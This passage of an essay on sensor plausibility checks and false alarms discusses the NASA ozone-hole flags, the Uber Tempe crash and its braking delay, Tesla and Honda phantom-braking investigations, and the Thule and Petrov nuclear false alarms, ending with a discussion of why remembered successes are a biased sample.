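| Wrong response | Schiaparelli's failed radar check; the unnoticed weight message on XL 888T | A backup mode; a specific and prominent warning |

Missing checks are the easiest to add, because the information needed was already on board in both cases. Wrong limits are harder to find. The Qantas filter passed tests with single spikes, steady jumps and slowly growing errors, and failed only on a particular sequence of readings, so testers have to vary the timing of false readings as well as their size.

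When sensors agree on a false reading, a different kind of measurement can expose the error, even if it is less precise than a good sensor. For instance, water in the angle-of-attack sensors does not affect a measurement of fuel used.

Schiaparelli's radar check had already failed for more than five seconds, and the software had no alternative way to land, so a better detector would not have corrected the wrong response.

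## Cases of true readings dismissed and false alarms recognised

A check that screens out unlikely readings will sometimes reject a true one, especially if its prior is out of date. The best-known example is the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, though the popular version of that story is largely wrong.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people wondered why NASA had not reported the loss first. The popular answer is that a computer discarded the low readings. According to *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a course text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, NASA scientists had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low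 values only when they searched the full record.

Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, tried to trace this story and received a letter from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters blamed a NASA colleague who had given a wrong answer on a television programme and did not work on ozone processing at the time. The software never deleted low readings, McPeters wrote. It flagged those below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong. (A layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick equals 100 Dobson units.)

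The flag relied on past experience. Nobody had ever reported a reliable value below 180, and some of the instrument's 50 million measurements a year were bound to be faulty, so a lower reading was probably an error. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) also gives a technical reason. The software relied on 21 typical profiles of how ozone varies with height. These covered totals from 200 to 650 units, so the software could not calculate reliable values far outside that range.

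This reasoning works for a single odd reading, but the number of flags rose suddenly when the team processed the data for October 1983. Random errors would not cluster over Antarctica in one season. A failing instrument would probably have affected other regions too, but Gavin Schmidt (2017) notes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that readings outside the polar region remained normal. The assumption that ozone would stay within its past range was no longer true.

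The team noticed the flags and sensibly compared the satellite data with a ground instrument at the South Pole. The ground instrument showed about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. However, its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, so the comparison made the correct satellite data look wrong.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1983 | Farman's co-author Jonathan Shanklin writes to a NASA centre about values of around 200 units, but no record shows that his letter reached the satellite team |
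| June to August 1984 (accounts differ) | The satellite team processes the October 1983 data and investigates the flags |
| October 1984 | New data from the South Pole confirm the satellite's low values |
| December 1984 | The team submits a summary of its results to a conference |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues publish their paper |
| August 1985 | The team presents its map of the ozone hole in Prague |

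Most of this account comes from NASA scientists defending their own work. But the conference summary predates Farman's paper, and the South Pole researchers withdrew their readings in 1986. Fleig and Bhartia also record in *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument* that the South Pole values for 1983–84 were unusually high.

Farman disagreed with part of it. In an interview that a reader quoted below Schmidt's article, he said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking. He thought the software should have reported how much data it had set aside each month. Such a count would be easy to add to any plausibility check and useful, because a sudden rise in flags can mean that the world has changed.

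The mistake delayed NASA by some months and lost it the credit for the discovery. Because the software had kept the flagged readings, the team could reprocess them with extended profiles. Schmidt thinks another group would soon have found the hole even without Farman, and that the effect on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals, would have been similar.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

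On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's readings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

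| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
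| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. These are reasonable default assumptions, but the woman's sideways movement should have corrected them. It didn't because the software discarded the object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane, so even a rough record of her positions would have shown that she was crossing. The repeated changes of label were also a reason to distrust every label and slow down.

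The NTSB found that the software did not treat people outside a crosswalk as intending to cross, but could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. In Tempe it lacked both the label and the history of movement. Smart Cities Dive simplifies these findings when it says the car did not stop because it wasn't programmed to react to jaywalkers.

#### The one-second delay

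Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. It reasoned that a sudden emergency might well be a software error, and that a human operator would brake if it was real.

Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions, so the worry was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of them.

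The assumption about the operator was wrong. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The software gave her no alert when the delay began. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed, but a rough calculation suggests it would not have prevented the collision. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h). Uber had limited the deceleration to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by only 5 m/s² per second. Within those limits, braking without the delay would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph (63 km/h) to about 35 mph (56 km/h). With the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been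 about 23 mph (37 km/h). However, the software would not have braked this hard, because it was designed not to brake fully once a collision was unavoidable.

The car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before the impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with the original limits, so discarding the tracking history probably did more harm than the delay.

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, but this was off while Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

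After the crash, Uber removed the delay, kept the tracking history when a label changed, and let the software predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). That is weak evidence about false alarms at the 45 mph (72 km/h) Uber had allowed before the crash.

### Unexpected braking in production cars

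In the opposite error, which drivers call phantom braking, a car brakes for no visible reason. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, 2022). By 4 May, the number had risen to 758, according to a letter from NHTSA to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022).

NHTSA (2026) ended the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, and announced this on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA had received 1,182 reports and Tesla 25,731. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports, or one for every 27 of the 695,000 cars. It found no crashes or injuries.

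These numbers do not give a false alarm rate, because drivers might report a single event or never report events that happen every week. Complaints also rose after media coverage and after the investigation opened.

In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds on a fast road. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The drivers were using cruise control or a more advanced assistance system. NHTSA treated the problem as separate from automatic emergency braking.

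NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data fitted the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The switch is a plausible cause, since a shadow can look like an obstacle to a camera but does not reflect radar, but the timing alone does not prove it. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before the investigation closed. The updates may have helped, but declining publicity could also explain some of the fall.

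Obstacles on a clear motorway are rare, but ignoring a real one could cause a collision at full speed. The danger of needless braking depends largely on the distance to the car behind. If a car slows by 15 mph (24 km/h) over two seconds and then keeps its new speed, a driver following 60 metres behind has ample time to react. If the gap is only 15 metres and the driver behind does nothing, the cars collide about 3.2 seconds after the braking starts.

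NHTSA stated that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

Complaints about Honda's automatic emergency braking were more serious. NHTSA received 1,294 complaints from drivers of the CR-V and Accord, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 alleged an injury. Carrier Management (2024) gives higher figures of 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents, probably because they include reports drivers made to Honda. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded its investigation, which covers about three million cars, to the stage required before it can demand a recall.

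Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. This argument also relies on expectations, since it treats a driver's mistake as more likely than a fault in the car. But many drivers said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. If a fault depends on a particular shadow, bridge or parked car, failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

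### The Moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, a new American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland appeared to detect a large missile attack from the Soviet Union. Its signals had bounced off the rising Moon. In the usual account, the computer put the certainty of an attack at 99.9%.

A radar that sends many pulses a second can match an echo to the wrong pulse, which can make a distant object appear to be within missile range. An echo from the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while one from a missile 3,000 kilometres away takes 0.02 seconds. As an illustration, suppose a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds and matches each echo to the latest pulse. A Moon echo that takes 2.57 seconds arrives 0.01 seconds after a later pulse, so the radar places the Moon 1,500 kilometres away.

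At NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, the Canadian deputy commander Roy Slemon reportedly asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting. Slemon argued that the Soviet Union was very unlikely to attack North America while its leader was there, so a fault in a new radar was the better explanation.

Khrushchev's whereabouts were useful evidence because no radar fault could affect them. They made a planned attack unlikely, but an accidental launch or a coup in Moscow remained possible. They also gave no indication of what had caused the echoes, which a comparison with the Moon's known position could have shown.

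If the attack had been real, each minute of doubt would have used up one of perhaps 15 minutes of warning. NORAD could reduce the harm from this delay without treating the alarm as true, because American bombers, unlike missiles, could be recalled after takeoff.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

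In later interviews, Petrov said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. An American first strike would need hundreds of warheads to destroy the Soviet missiles before they could be used. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new.

Suppose that one in 50 real first strikes would appear on the screens as five launches, compared with one in five false alarms. By Bayes' rule, seeing five launches would then divide the odds of an attack by ten. If Petrov had thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely before considering the number, the probability of an attack would fall from 50% to about 9%. That is still high for a nuclear attack, and Petrov said afterwards that he had not been certain.

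Petrov's argument applied only to a deliberate, full-scale first strike. An unauthorised launch, the opening of a larger attack or a strike aimed only at the Soviet leadership could each have involved five missiles. An attacker who knew his reasoning could have started with five on purpose. The four later reports added little evidence that the attack was real, because they came from the same satellite system and could share the same error.

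If the five missiles had been real, Petrov's decision would have given the Soviet leadership several minutes less to respond, out of a flight time of about half an hour. The missiles could have killed a great many people, but they could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so the country could still have retaliated afterwards. Ground radars would also have detected them before they arrived. But a false report of an attack could have led to nuclear war. Even a 9% chance that the attack was real could therefore justify waiting.

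Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to decide what to do, and nobody knows whether they would have waited for the radars. The common claim that he saved the world depends on what they would have done.

### Why remembered successes are a biased sample

Thule and Petrov can make human judgement look like a reliable safeguard against false alarms. But in both cases the alarm was false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have done just as well. The following invented record compares two officers who each face 20 false alarms and one true one:

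| | Correct on false alarms | Correct on the true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every alarm | 20 of 20 | 0 of 1 |
| Checks another source before deciding | 19 of 20 | 1 of 1 |

The careless officer looks better when judged only on false alarms. The record of nuclear warnings contains only false alarms, because no early-warning centre has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack. Even a complete record could not show how often officers would dismiss a true alarm.

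The outcome also affects which cases become known. If an officer had passed on a false alarm and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. Less dramatic cases are forgotten because few people retell a story about a technician who checked an alarm and found a loose cable.

Reports of failures are selective too. The Tempe crash led to a detailed investigation of the one-second delay, but there is no comparable record of the times when the delay prevented needless braking. Without that record, nobody can calculate whether the delay made Uber's cars safer or more dangerous overall. Retelling can also change the facts, as it did with the ozone readings, where a simpler story about automatic deletion replaced the account of the faulty ground instrument.

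A fairer test would count every alarm, whatever its outcome, and add realistic drills that simulate true alarms. The drills can make up for the lack of real ones only if the people on duty don't know they are being tested. With nuclear weapons, people who mistook a secret drill for a real attack could start a war.
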